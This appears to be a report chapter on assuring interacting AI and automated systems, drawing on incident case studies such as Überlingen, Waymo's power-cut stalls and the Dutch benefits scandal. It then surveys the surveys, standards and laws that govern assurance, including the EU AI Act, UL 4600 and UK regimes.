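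The sequence of events is well established, but people have disagreed more about how to weigh the causes. BFU found no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned in either aircraft. It named the controller's late instruction and the crew's descent as immediate causes. It also named systemic causes: the contradictory rules on TCAS, and managers who had not ensured proper night staffing and had tolerated single-controller working for years. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* nevertheless summarises the inquiry as blaming mainly human error. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Swiss air traffic company drew the widest criticism and accepted that its training and safety management had been deficient.

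The systemic explanation is more useful for preventing another accident. If two safety systems can give opposite orders and the crew has about half a minute to choose, replacing the people involved will not remove the danger.

### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many taxis sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and taxis waited in junctions and traffic lanes.

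SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised a public hearing on the incident in March 2026. At least three taxis directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One of these was the substation fire that had caused the power cut, which had stopped the taxis.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At the time of the hearing, the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. Even if all 70 had worked on San Francisco, they would have needed almost half an hour to clear 1,000 simultaneous requests at two minutes each.

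Waymo had a rule for what one taxi should do at a dark signal, but it lacked a requirement for the fleet that limited how many taxis may wait in the same district and provided enough assistants to keep within that limit. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the taxis. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some taxis were blocking others, a kind of circular dependency that Carhart and colleagues call "deadlock". Operators would then have to move the taxis in the right order, which is difficult if they treat each one as independent.

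The number of stranded taxis is uncertain. SFCTA and KQED both put it at more than 1,500, but city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo had about 1,000 taxis in the city (Axios, 2025, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*), so the nearly 1,600 stoppages probably include some taxis more than once.

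Waymo told state regulators that its vehicles had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). This is consistent with the city's account, but gives little indication of how serious each instance was. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the taxis had obstructed traffic.

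The backlog is also only a partial explanation. Smith suggests that the phone network may have failed, that the taxis may have rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo may have managed the queue of requests badly. Each problem would need a different remedy. Waymo has since given its taxis more information about power cuts and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. At the hearing, it would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices, which would help in more kinds of emergency than a better response to dark traffic signals would.

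### Waymo's taxis in freeway closures

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of the taxis had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). A separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a taxi trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic.

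The taxis depended on two other systems here. Road crews choose which lanes to close and mark them with temporary signs and barriers, and police can use their vehicles to override the normal rules of the road. Both systems rely on drivers to recognise improvised instructions. The taxis should have been required to obey temporary closures and traffic control even when these contradict the usual road layout.

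Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they are hazards rather than accidents. The DMV called them an "imminent hazard". Workers on foot have little protection from a vehicle that enters a closure at freeway speed. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but these did not solve the problem.

Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets. The company had offered them in five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Pausing everywhere makes sense if the fault lies in software that all the taxis share.

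It has not been established why the taxis entered the closure. They might have failed to recognise the barriers, relied on an outdated map, or recognised the closure and planned a bad route around it. Three taxis entered, which suggests a common cause. But three human drivers might also follow one another past a badly placed sign, so the DMV would need to know how other drivers behaved at the same spot. Its restriction remains until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective.

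### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes three linked elements: stored intelligence about targets, the AI-enabled Maven system from the American company Palantir, and the people who used its output. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude.

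According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. If the reports are right, an old record entered a fast process and people at later stages did not check it again. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That rate shows how much checking the arrangement needed, but not how long anyone spent on the school, because several teams could have worked in parallel.

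The missing requirement appears to be an ethical one, that before each strike a named person should confirm what the building is used for, using evidence with a stated date, and be accountable for that judgement. Without a published inquiry, outsiders cannot tell whether the military broke such a rule or did not have one.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir's claim could be true even if the software contributed to the deaths, because a program can work as designed and still show an outdated record to someone who trusts it.

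The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A supplier that does not know how a customer used its model cannot provide evidence that the use was justified. The people who approved the strike might also be unable to explain what the model contributed. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the case is good evidence of a gap in accountability but weak evidence of what the AI did.

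### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. For years, the Dutch Tax Administration wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters and ordered them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as tax officials. The government resigned in January 2021.

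Several systems contributed to the harm. Population registers supplied personal data, including nationality. From 2013, a risk-scoring model ranked claims by how likely they were to be wrong. Staff checked the claims with the highest scores but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no explanation of the scores. Other officials recovered the money, under rules that could require repayment of the whole benefit for a small error.

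The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one input to the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The authority also found a problem with data passed between public bodies. The registers stopped recording second nationalities for Dutch citizens in 2014, but in 2018 the Tax Administration still held and used this information about some 1.4 million people.

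The missing requirement was a limit on the difference in outcomes between groups across the whole process. Suppose the model selects 2% of claims from one group and 1% from another, and officials then demand full repayment in a quarter of the selected cases from each group. Families in the first group are twice as likely to face this ruinous demand, at 0.5% against 0.25%. An auditor who examined only the repayment office would miss this difference.

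Official inquiries have established that the processing was discriminatory and that parents were treated unjustly, but it is harder to determine how much of the harm the model caused. Many of the worst cases began when investigators suspected a childcare agency and stopped payments to all its customers, which did not require a risk score. The repayment rules would have ruined families however officials had selected them. Removing nationality from the model would have made selection fairer but left those rules, the most destructive part of the process, in place.

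### General Motors and drivers' data

Modern cars can report their position and how people drive them. General Motors (GM) collected such data through its OnStar service and Smart Driver, a feature that offered feedback on driving habits. GM sold data to brokers, who compiled reports on individual drivers and supplied them to insurers. A driver might have dealt with GM and an insurer but not with a broker.

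*Automakers Are Sharing Consumers' Driving Behavior With Insurance Companies* (Hill, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes a Chevrolet driver whose insurance premium rose by 21%. He asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file, which listed 640 trips with details such as sudden braking and fast acceleration. An insurance agent told him the file had been a factor in the price.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against GM in January 2025. It alleged that the company had used a misleading enrolment process, collected precise locations (sometimes every three seconds), and sold data from millions of vehicles without drivers' informed consent. The final order, from January 2026, bans GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, the company must generally obtain clear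 consent before it collects such data.

Under contextual integrity, a driver who wants feedback on braking has accepted a flow of information from the car to its maker for that purpose. A flow to an insurer for pricing needs a separate condition, which was missing here. Even perfect protection against hackers by the brokers and insurers would not have corrected this, because the information had already left its original setting under a defective permission. To check the permission, an insurer would have had to look at how GM enrolled its customers.

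The data sales and the terms of the order are established, but the case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the FTC's allegations about consent. The case also did not establish how many drivers paid more. Insurers combine many factors in a price, so one driver's higher premium does not show how much of the increase came from the car's data, or whether careful drivers paid less.

### Frequency and hindsight

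One well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. The Überlingen mid-air collision, for example, showed that two working safety systems are not always safer than one. Investigators can also test a remedy against such a case by asking at which point in the timeline it would have changed what people did.

A single accident cannot show how likely such accidents are. The Tupolev's crew might have been one of ten crews who ever followed a controller against TCAS, or one of ten thousand. The risk of a collision would be 10% in the first case and 0.01% in the second, and BFU's timeline would be the same in both. To estimate the risk, someone would also have to count the crews who did this and did not collide.

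The quiet nights in Zurich illustrate the opposite mistake, which is to treat a lack of accidents as proof of safety. If the practice of leaving one controller on duty had lasted five years, it would have covered about 1,800 nights without a collision, and it could easily have felt safe to everyone involved. But by the rule of three, that record would support only the claim that collisions happen on fewer than one night in 600, which is a terrible standard for air travel.

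The quality of the evidence also depends on who has the power to investigate. BFU had cockpit recordings, radar data and the cooperation of several countries. San Francisco's supervisors could question Waymo at a hearing, but did not get all the answers. People may therefore know more about how aviation accidents happen because aviation has better investigators, rather than because its accidents are easier to explain.

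Hindsight distorts all of these accounts. Carhart and colleagues warn that a clear narrative can make an event look simple and predictable when it was neither. They add that the decisive conditions may have existed only briefly and left no trace. Investigators never found a specific cause for the Baltimore derailment.

One safeguard is to look for warnings written before the event. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* recounts how two Japanese airliners nearly collided in January 2001 when a controller contradicted TCAS. The danger at Überlingen was therefore foreseeable, although Japan's report on the incident came out eleven days after the collision there. In late 2024, a year before San Francisco's power cut, a US government advisory committee recommended emergency plans for automated transport. Smith and a colleague had also called for planning that allowed for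 remote assistants being overwhelmed.

Such warnings are easy to find once an investigator knows what to look for. To judge whether Waymo should have acted on this one, it would help to know how many other dangers experts warned about at the time and how many of those have never happened.

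## Surveys, standards and laws in current practice

Experts' warnings have little effect unless someone has a duty to act on them. Laws and standards create these duties, usually for one organisation at a time, and surveys give some idea of how organisations fulfil them. The surveys suggest that organisations understand the AI they build themselves much better than the AI they buy from others.

### AI that financial firms did not build

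The most detailed recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. Banks, insurers, investment firms and others sent 196 responses, and 105 respondents completed the full survey, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported. Their share of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to a firm, was 53%, up from 35% in 2024, Wraight reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

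Third-party systems rose to 53% of those rated highly important, but firms gave that rating to only 7% of their systems in 2026, compared with 16% in 2024. Important third-party systems therefore fell from about 5.6% of all systems to about 3.7%, although their number grew. The regulators cautioned that the two surveys differed in scope and in who responded.

Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. If these percentages refer to the 105 firms that completed the full survey, the 24% represents about 25 firms.

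These figures are for firms, not systems. The ten firms with the most AI reported 43% of all the systems, so the share of third-party systems that firms understand deeply could be well above or below 24%. Each firm also judged for itself whether its understanding was deep. Firms answering their own regulators have a reason to look careful, so the true figure is more likely to be lower than higher.

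The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 46% of firms said they had a partial understanding of the AI they used and 34% a complete one. The question covered all of a firm's AI together, so a firm could have moved from "complete" to "partial" just by buying more systems. The two years' answers therefore do not form a trend, and it is hard to tell whether understanding has improved.

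Relying on a legal contract can be reasonable, but such a contract serves a different purpose from the technical contracts that engineers use to combine systems. A clause that obliges a vendor to follow good practice lets the buyer sue if the vendor fails to do so. Engineers cannot use that clause to check whether two systems are compatible, because it does not state what the system guarantees or under what conditions.

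Vendors' assurances also lose value when many firms share a vendor. If ten banks receive the same document about the same model, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and any mistake in it affects all ten. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Critical dependence on third parties was a high or severe concern for 40% of firms at present, and for 63% when they rated the next one to three years.

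Written policies are much more common than checks. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms in the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported each of ongoing monitoring, leakage testing and periodic reviews. Wraight adds that 54% found it difficult to apply model risk management, the usual way of checking financial models, to vendors' models. The FCA heard something similar from about 140 firms in 2025. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA called it a "challenge" to assess suppliers' AI against a firm's own risk framework, but introduced no new requirements in response.

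Financial firms have regulators who can demand answers, and larger compliance departments than most organisations. An ambulance service that buys dispatch software probably knows less about it than a bank knows about its vendor's model, although this survey cannot confirm that.

### What transport organisations told the US government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the US Department of Transportation to explore the opportunities and challenges of AI. The department published open questions in May 2024 and received 112 responses. In *Summary of RFI Responses*, Atkinson, Choi and colleagues (2024) summarised the 95 they judged relevant.

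| Type of respondent | Responses |
|---|---|
| Industry | 55 |
| Academic | 15 |
| Nonprofit | 13 |
| Public sector | 4 |
| Individuals | 4 |
| Labour organisations | 2 |
| Federally funded research centres | 2 |

Respondents chose whether to take part, so they were not a representative sample, and most answered only some of the questions. Only four responses came from public bodies such as the Texas Department of Transportation, although public bodies run most roads and signals. Atkinson and colleagues mostly attribute views to "numerous" or "several" respondents, so their summary can show that a concern exists but not how common it is.

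Many respondents wanted assurance to move from standards for particular uses of AI towards a more general framework for trust. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton argued that trustworthy models must be explainable and need formal tests and verification. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted trust to extend to the data and goals behind a model, though this, like the other proposals, concerns the properties of one system.

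Some of the other answers address the problems of combined systems more directly. MetroLab Network, which works with local governments, said that current infrastructure was not designed for AI. Viva, a company that works with traffic video, noted that existing roadside cameras often produce pictures too poor for AI to analyse accurately. In the invented city, poor pictures might make the transport department's position data unreliable even if its software were excellent. MetroLab also reported that local governments may hesitate to adopt AI because companies will not reveal how it works, which is the same complaint British financial firms make about their vendors.

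On privacy, Cyber Florida pointed to the growing volume of data that vehicles exchange with one another and with roadside equipment. On equity, the Patient Helpline warned that facial recognition is less accurate for people of color and for people who use canes, walkers or wheelchairs. Atkinson and colleagues also say that one challenge for traffic and transit is managing how probabilistic models may interact in unpredictable ways. They give this only half a sentence, although it is the central problem for anyone assuring a city's systems.

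About half of the respondents answered a question on "autonomous mobility ecosystems", in which vehicles, maps and infrastructure work together. They mostly named policy and regulation as barriers, rather than the technology. This may reflect who responded, since companies have little reason to name the technology they sell as an obstacle.

### The market for third-party assurance

A buyer that cannot examine a system itself could hire an outside assessor. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market but acknowledged that independent assessors make up a relatively small part of it. It valued the companies' contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion in 2024 and expects this to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcomes the barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year. An earlier official estimate for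 2035 was £6.53 billion, about a third as much, so neither number is a good basis for planning.

Bourne and Leader's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance* describes the four obstacles in the roadmap. The standard that assurance should meet is unclear. Too few people are qualified, because the work requires some combination of knowledge of machine learning, law, ethics, data governance and technical standards. Assessors struggle to get information about the systems they assess, and have few places to develop new methods together.

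The government responded in June 2026 by launching a consortium to organise the profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs it. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says the consortium's task is to write a code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies. The code will be voluntary. The trade association techUK leads an advisory group for companies that build, buy and deploy AI, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). TechUK's *One year on* reports that, a year after the roadmap, work was still under way on the code, the skills framework and a map of the information that developers should give assessors.

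The map could help assessors of a single product. Companies sometimes withhold information to protect trade secrets or security, but sometimes they do not know what an auditor needs, and a standard list would help with that. It would help less in the city, where an assessor hired by the taxi company to study power cuts needs the electricity company's circuit plans and the ambulance service's journey times. Neither organisation is the assessor's client or the developer of the product under assessment.

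Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models before release, has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on their goodwill. A private assessor certified by the new profession would have no more power to demand access.

Better measurement may be easier to achieve. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, runs a new Centre for AI Measurement, and in September 2026 it asked for evidence on which testing problems to address first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its result and how far the result applies in the buyer's setting. For the taxis, a useful certificate would therefore name the siren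 used in the trials, so that a buyer could check whether the ambulance service had changed it.

### Who should vouch for assessors, and who should pay them

The government chose to start with the roadmap's option of certifying individual assessors, and left certifying their processes and accrediting their firms for later. The law firm Wiggin (2025) reports that the government did so because it considered the market too new for anyone to write general requirements for firms.

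The case for accrediting AI assurance firms sooner is that they already sell these services, as ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* notes, and buyers have few ways to tell a good assessor from a bad one. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks certifiers, has not accredited them. The case for waiting is that accreditation makes methods hard to change. Accreditation today would also mostly cover firms' ability to assess one system at a time, and buyers might assume it covered more. Waiting seems right for assessments of combined systems, where nobody has an established method, but it is harder to defend for narrower services such as bias audits, whose methods are much better established.

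Individual certification also does not stop a client from dropping an auditor who reports bad news, and a code of ethics does not replace the lost income. This matters most when the company under assessment chooses and pays its own assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and many people blamed that arrangement for overly generous ratings.

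If buyers pay instead, the assessor works for someone who wants to know the truth. But forty banks that use one vendor might then pay for forty similar assessments, and the vendor could refuse to cooperate with any of them. Public funding avoids both problems, at a cost to taxpayers who may never use the product. Some American respondents favoured such spending. The American Society of Civil Engineers wanted federal investment in assessment tools, and Cyber Florida called for a programme to audit AI models. The UK has set up an £11 million fund for new tools and methods. The fund equals about 1% of the market's annual value and does not cover routine assessments.

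Joint assessments are also hard to fund when systems have several owners. Suppose assessing the city's four systems together would cost £400,000 and save each organisation £150,000 in claims and lost business. Together they would gain £200,000, but none would pay for the assessment alone, and each would be better off if the other three paid. Voluntary markets tend to supply too little of anything that also benefits those who don't pay for it. The city could charge each organisation £100,000 as a condition of using its roads, but it would need the legal power to do so, and that power might not cover the electricity company's cables.

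### What the rules demand of a part and of the whole

Standards and laws can impose duties that a market would not. The table compares the main standards and laws by their requirements for a single system and for its surroundings.

| Rule | Legal force | Demands on one system | Demands about the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | Voluntary | An argument, with evidence, that the vehicle's AI is acceptably safe | Consider outside AI that affects the vehicle |
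| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), autonomous products | Voluntary | A safety case, independent assessment and monitoring in use | Cover other road users and infrastructure within the product's case |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839, 21840 and 21841 (2019), systems of systems | Voluntary | Consider the wider arrangement at each stage of the system's life | Guidance on engineering the whole, and names for its types |
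| EU AI Act (2024) | Law | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems | After sale, analyse interaction with other AI systems "where relevant" |
| JSP 936 (2024), AI in UK defence | Mandatory within the ministry | Ethical risk assessment, and approval at a level that matches the risk | Named senior officers accountable across each defence organisation |
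| Singapore principles for AI agents (2026) | Voluntary | Limited permissions, traceable identity, human oversight and others | Stability when several agents interact |
| UK critical third parties regime (2025) | Law | Resilience duties for four suppliers | Regulators oversee suppliers that a whole sector shares |

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 ends at the vehicle. If the taxis use detections from the transport department's roadside cameras, the taxi company has to consider how a missed pedestrian in those data could affect a taxi, but the development of the camera system is out of scope. The specification also deals with unsafe behaviour by individual vehicles, so it does not clearly cover eighty taxis that each stop safely in a power cut.

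UL 4600 is broader and requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and its interactions with other road users. It also provides long lists of prompts to help teams avoid missing hazards, and a diligent team could well identify the power cut this way. But the standard sets no numerical pass mark for safety, so a company still chooses how much delay to ambulances is acceptable, and the company can conform to the standard without the ambulance service's agreement.

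The three standards on systems of systems are the most relevant to the city's problem, although none is specific to AI. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839, the team responsible for one system considers how it will affect and depend on the larger arrangement at each stage, from first concept to retirement. If the taxi company had followed this standard when cutting the number of remote assistants, it would have had to consider who else relied on them. ISO/IEC/IEEE 21840 gives guidance on applying ordinary engineering processes to the whole arrangement, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 21841 defines four types of arrangement, from directed to virtual. The guidance in 21840 is much easier to use when someone has authority over the whole, which no one has in a virtual arrangement.

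### The EU AI Act in the invented city

The EU AI Act would treat the city's four systems in at least three different ways. The Act lists software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches ambulances as high-risk. The signal controller and the electricity demand forecasts are high-risk only if they are safety components in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, which is likely for the controller but doubtful for the forecasts. Road vehicles come under separate EU law on vehicle approval, and most of the Act's requirements can apply to the taxis only through future rules under that law.

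For the uses on its list that matter here, the provider assesses its own system, and no outside assessor has to take part. After sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and, where relevant, analyse its interaction with other AI systems. This duty to analyse interactions is one of the few legal duties anywhere that directly concern combinations of systems. Its weakness is that the provider initially decides what is relevant, using information from its own customers. The maker of the dispatch software might reasonably look at the signals, because its software contacts them, but never consider taxi charging.

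The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The UK leaves this to voluntary guidance. The Act's requirement applies only within the supply chain. The taxi company supplies nothing to the ambulance service, so the Act does not require an agreement between them.

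The Act addresses equity and ethics mainly by requiring public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use many high-risk systems. The ambulance service would have to assess its dispatch software. The transport department would not have to assess its signals, because the Act exempts safety components of critical infrastructure, including road traffic, from this requirement. Half of the south's four-minute delay comes from the shortage of signals that give ambulances priority, and an assessment of dispatch alone could miss this cause, much as a bias audit would.

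These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Opponents replied that the delay leaves people without protection from systems already in use. Both points are true. The standards will have to cover interaction between systems unusually well to make up for how little the Act specifies about it.

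### Rules with somebody in charge

JSP 936 governs AI in the UK's Ministry of Defence. It puts into practice five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The policy could work well for combined systems because the ministry commissions, pays for and operates most of what it connects. If two of its systems interfere with each other, the ministry can order a change to either one. It has no such authority over systems outside the ministry, so the policy would not cover an ally's system in a joint operation.

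Most AI agents work without a shared central authority. In May 2026 researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety, and a companion document on AI agents lists ten principles for managing their risks, including multi-agent stability. Its inclusion matters because the other nine, such as least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), can mostly be satisfied one agent at a time. The participants acknowledged that practice on multi-agent systems is less mature than on some of the other principles and is still being researched, and that no single organisation can ensure agents are reliable, secure and trustworthy. Assurers therefore need multi-agent stability but have few established ways to achieve it.

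Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate suppliers on which the financial system depends. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority, said that when many firms share a provider, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". The Treasury has designated four suppliers, all cloud companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Financial regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026.

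This is a direct response to correlated failure that no individual bank could have made. But the regime covers resilience, not whether shared software treats customers fairly, and Wraight notes that financial firms remain responsible for their own checks on suppliers. The regime also depends on the sector having strong regulators. The city's four organisations belong to transport, health and energy, and a regulator of any one of these sectors would have no authority over the others.

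### US policy on equity after Executive Order 14110

Governments can also withdraw rules. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal agencies to advance equity and guard against discrimination by algorithms. A White House memorandum of March 2024 required agencies to check whether AI that affected people's rights performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and to stop using a system if they could not adequately reduce the resulting discrimination.

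Three days after the revocation, a new order called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A replacement memorandum followed in April 2025. It kept the requirements that agencies test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, maintain human oversight and provide a way to appeal. The high-impact category still includes AI with significant effects on civil rights or privacy, but the memorandum dropped the explicit requirements on equity. Another order that month directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which can make a practice unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them.

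The change is limited. The memoranda governed federal agencies' own use of AI, so they never applied to a private taxi company. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and an executive order cannot repeal the disparate-impact liability that Congress wrote into law for employers. But agencies no longer have a general duty to look for gaps between groups, and such gaps are seldom found without a deliberate search.

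According to the April order, disparate-impact liability practically forces organisations to consider race to avoid being sued, which conflicts with treating people as individuals. Supporters of the change also objected that equity has no settled meaning. This objection has some merit because fairness measures can conflict, and under the old memorandum officials had to decide which gaps were significant with little public debate. Removing the requirement also saves agencies time and money.

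Critics of the change replied that serious disparities often arise without intent. For example, the developers of the American hospital software that passed over sick Black patients set out to predict costs and did so accurately, so a rule limited to intentional discrimination would not have covered the resulting disparity. Critics also argued that dropping the measurement does not make a system neutral, since it leaves in place whatever distribution the system produces.

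Combined systems strengthen the critics' case, because when a gap arises from the interaction of several organisations, there may be no decision whose intention anyone could examine. Southern callers waited longer because the electricity company wanted to protect its network and the taxi company wanted cheap power. The supporters' best argument concerns what organisations do to close a gap, and it is a much weaker argument against measuring one. An agency could publish ambulance times by district every month and let elected officials decide whether to act. The old requirements combined measurement with a duty to reduce the gap, and the revocation removed both.

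### What compliance leaves untested

A compliance record is evidence that a particular organisation carried out certain activities, for a particular version of a system, by a certain date. It is useful because it has to name someone, and because the logs that a law requires may later let investigators work out what happened. A company that cannot produce the record has probably neglected the work, but having the record does not show that the work was done well. Many standards require more thorough checks of the steps than of the result.

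Finding out whether compliance prevents harm would take a different kind of study, one that compares injuries, delays or unfair decisions at organisations that comply with those at similar organisations that do not. The finance survey could be a starting point. Only about half of its firms monitor their AI continuously, so researchers could in principle check whether the others have more failures. Firms that monitor continuously might report more failures at first because they notice more of them.

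Suppose all the postponed laws are in force and every organisation in the city meets all its obligations. The taxi company has a safety case that an independent assessor has accepted. The ambulance service has assessed its software's effects on fundamental rights, and the transport department has a risk management system for its signals. If the electricity company then disconnects a district, the taxis can still block the ambulances without any organisation having breached an obligation.

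None of these rules requires the four organisations to rehearse a power cut together, or to tell one another when they change something. A rehearsal would have exposed the queue for remote assistants, and a notice of change would have revealed the new siren. Either duty would be easy to write, but deciding who must comply is harder. The electricity company is best placed to prevent the blockage, because it can warn the other three. If its forecasting software does not count as a safety component, the company also has the fewest duties of the four under the AI Act.
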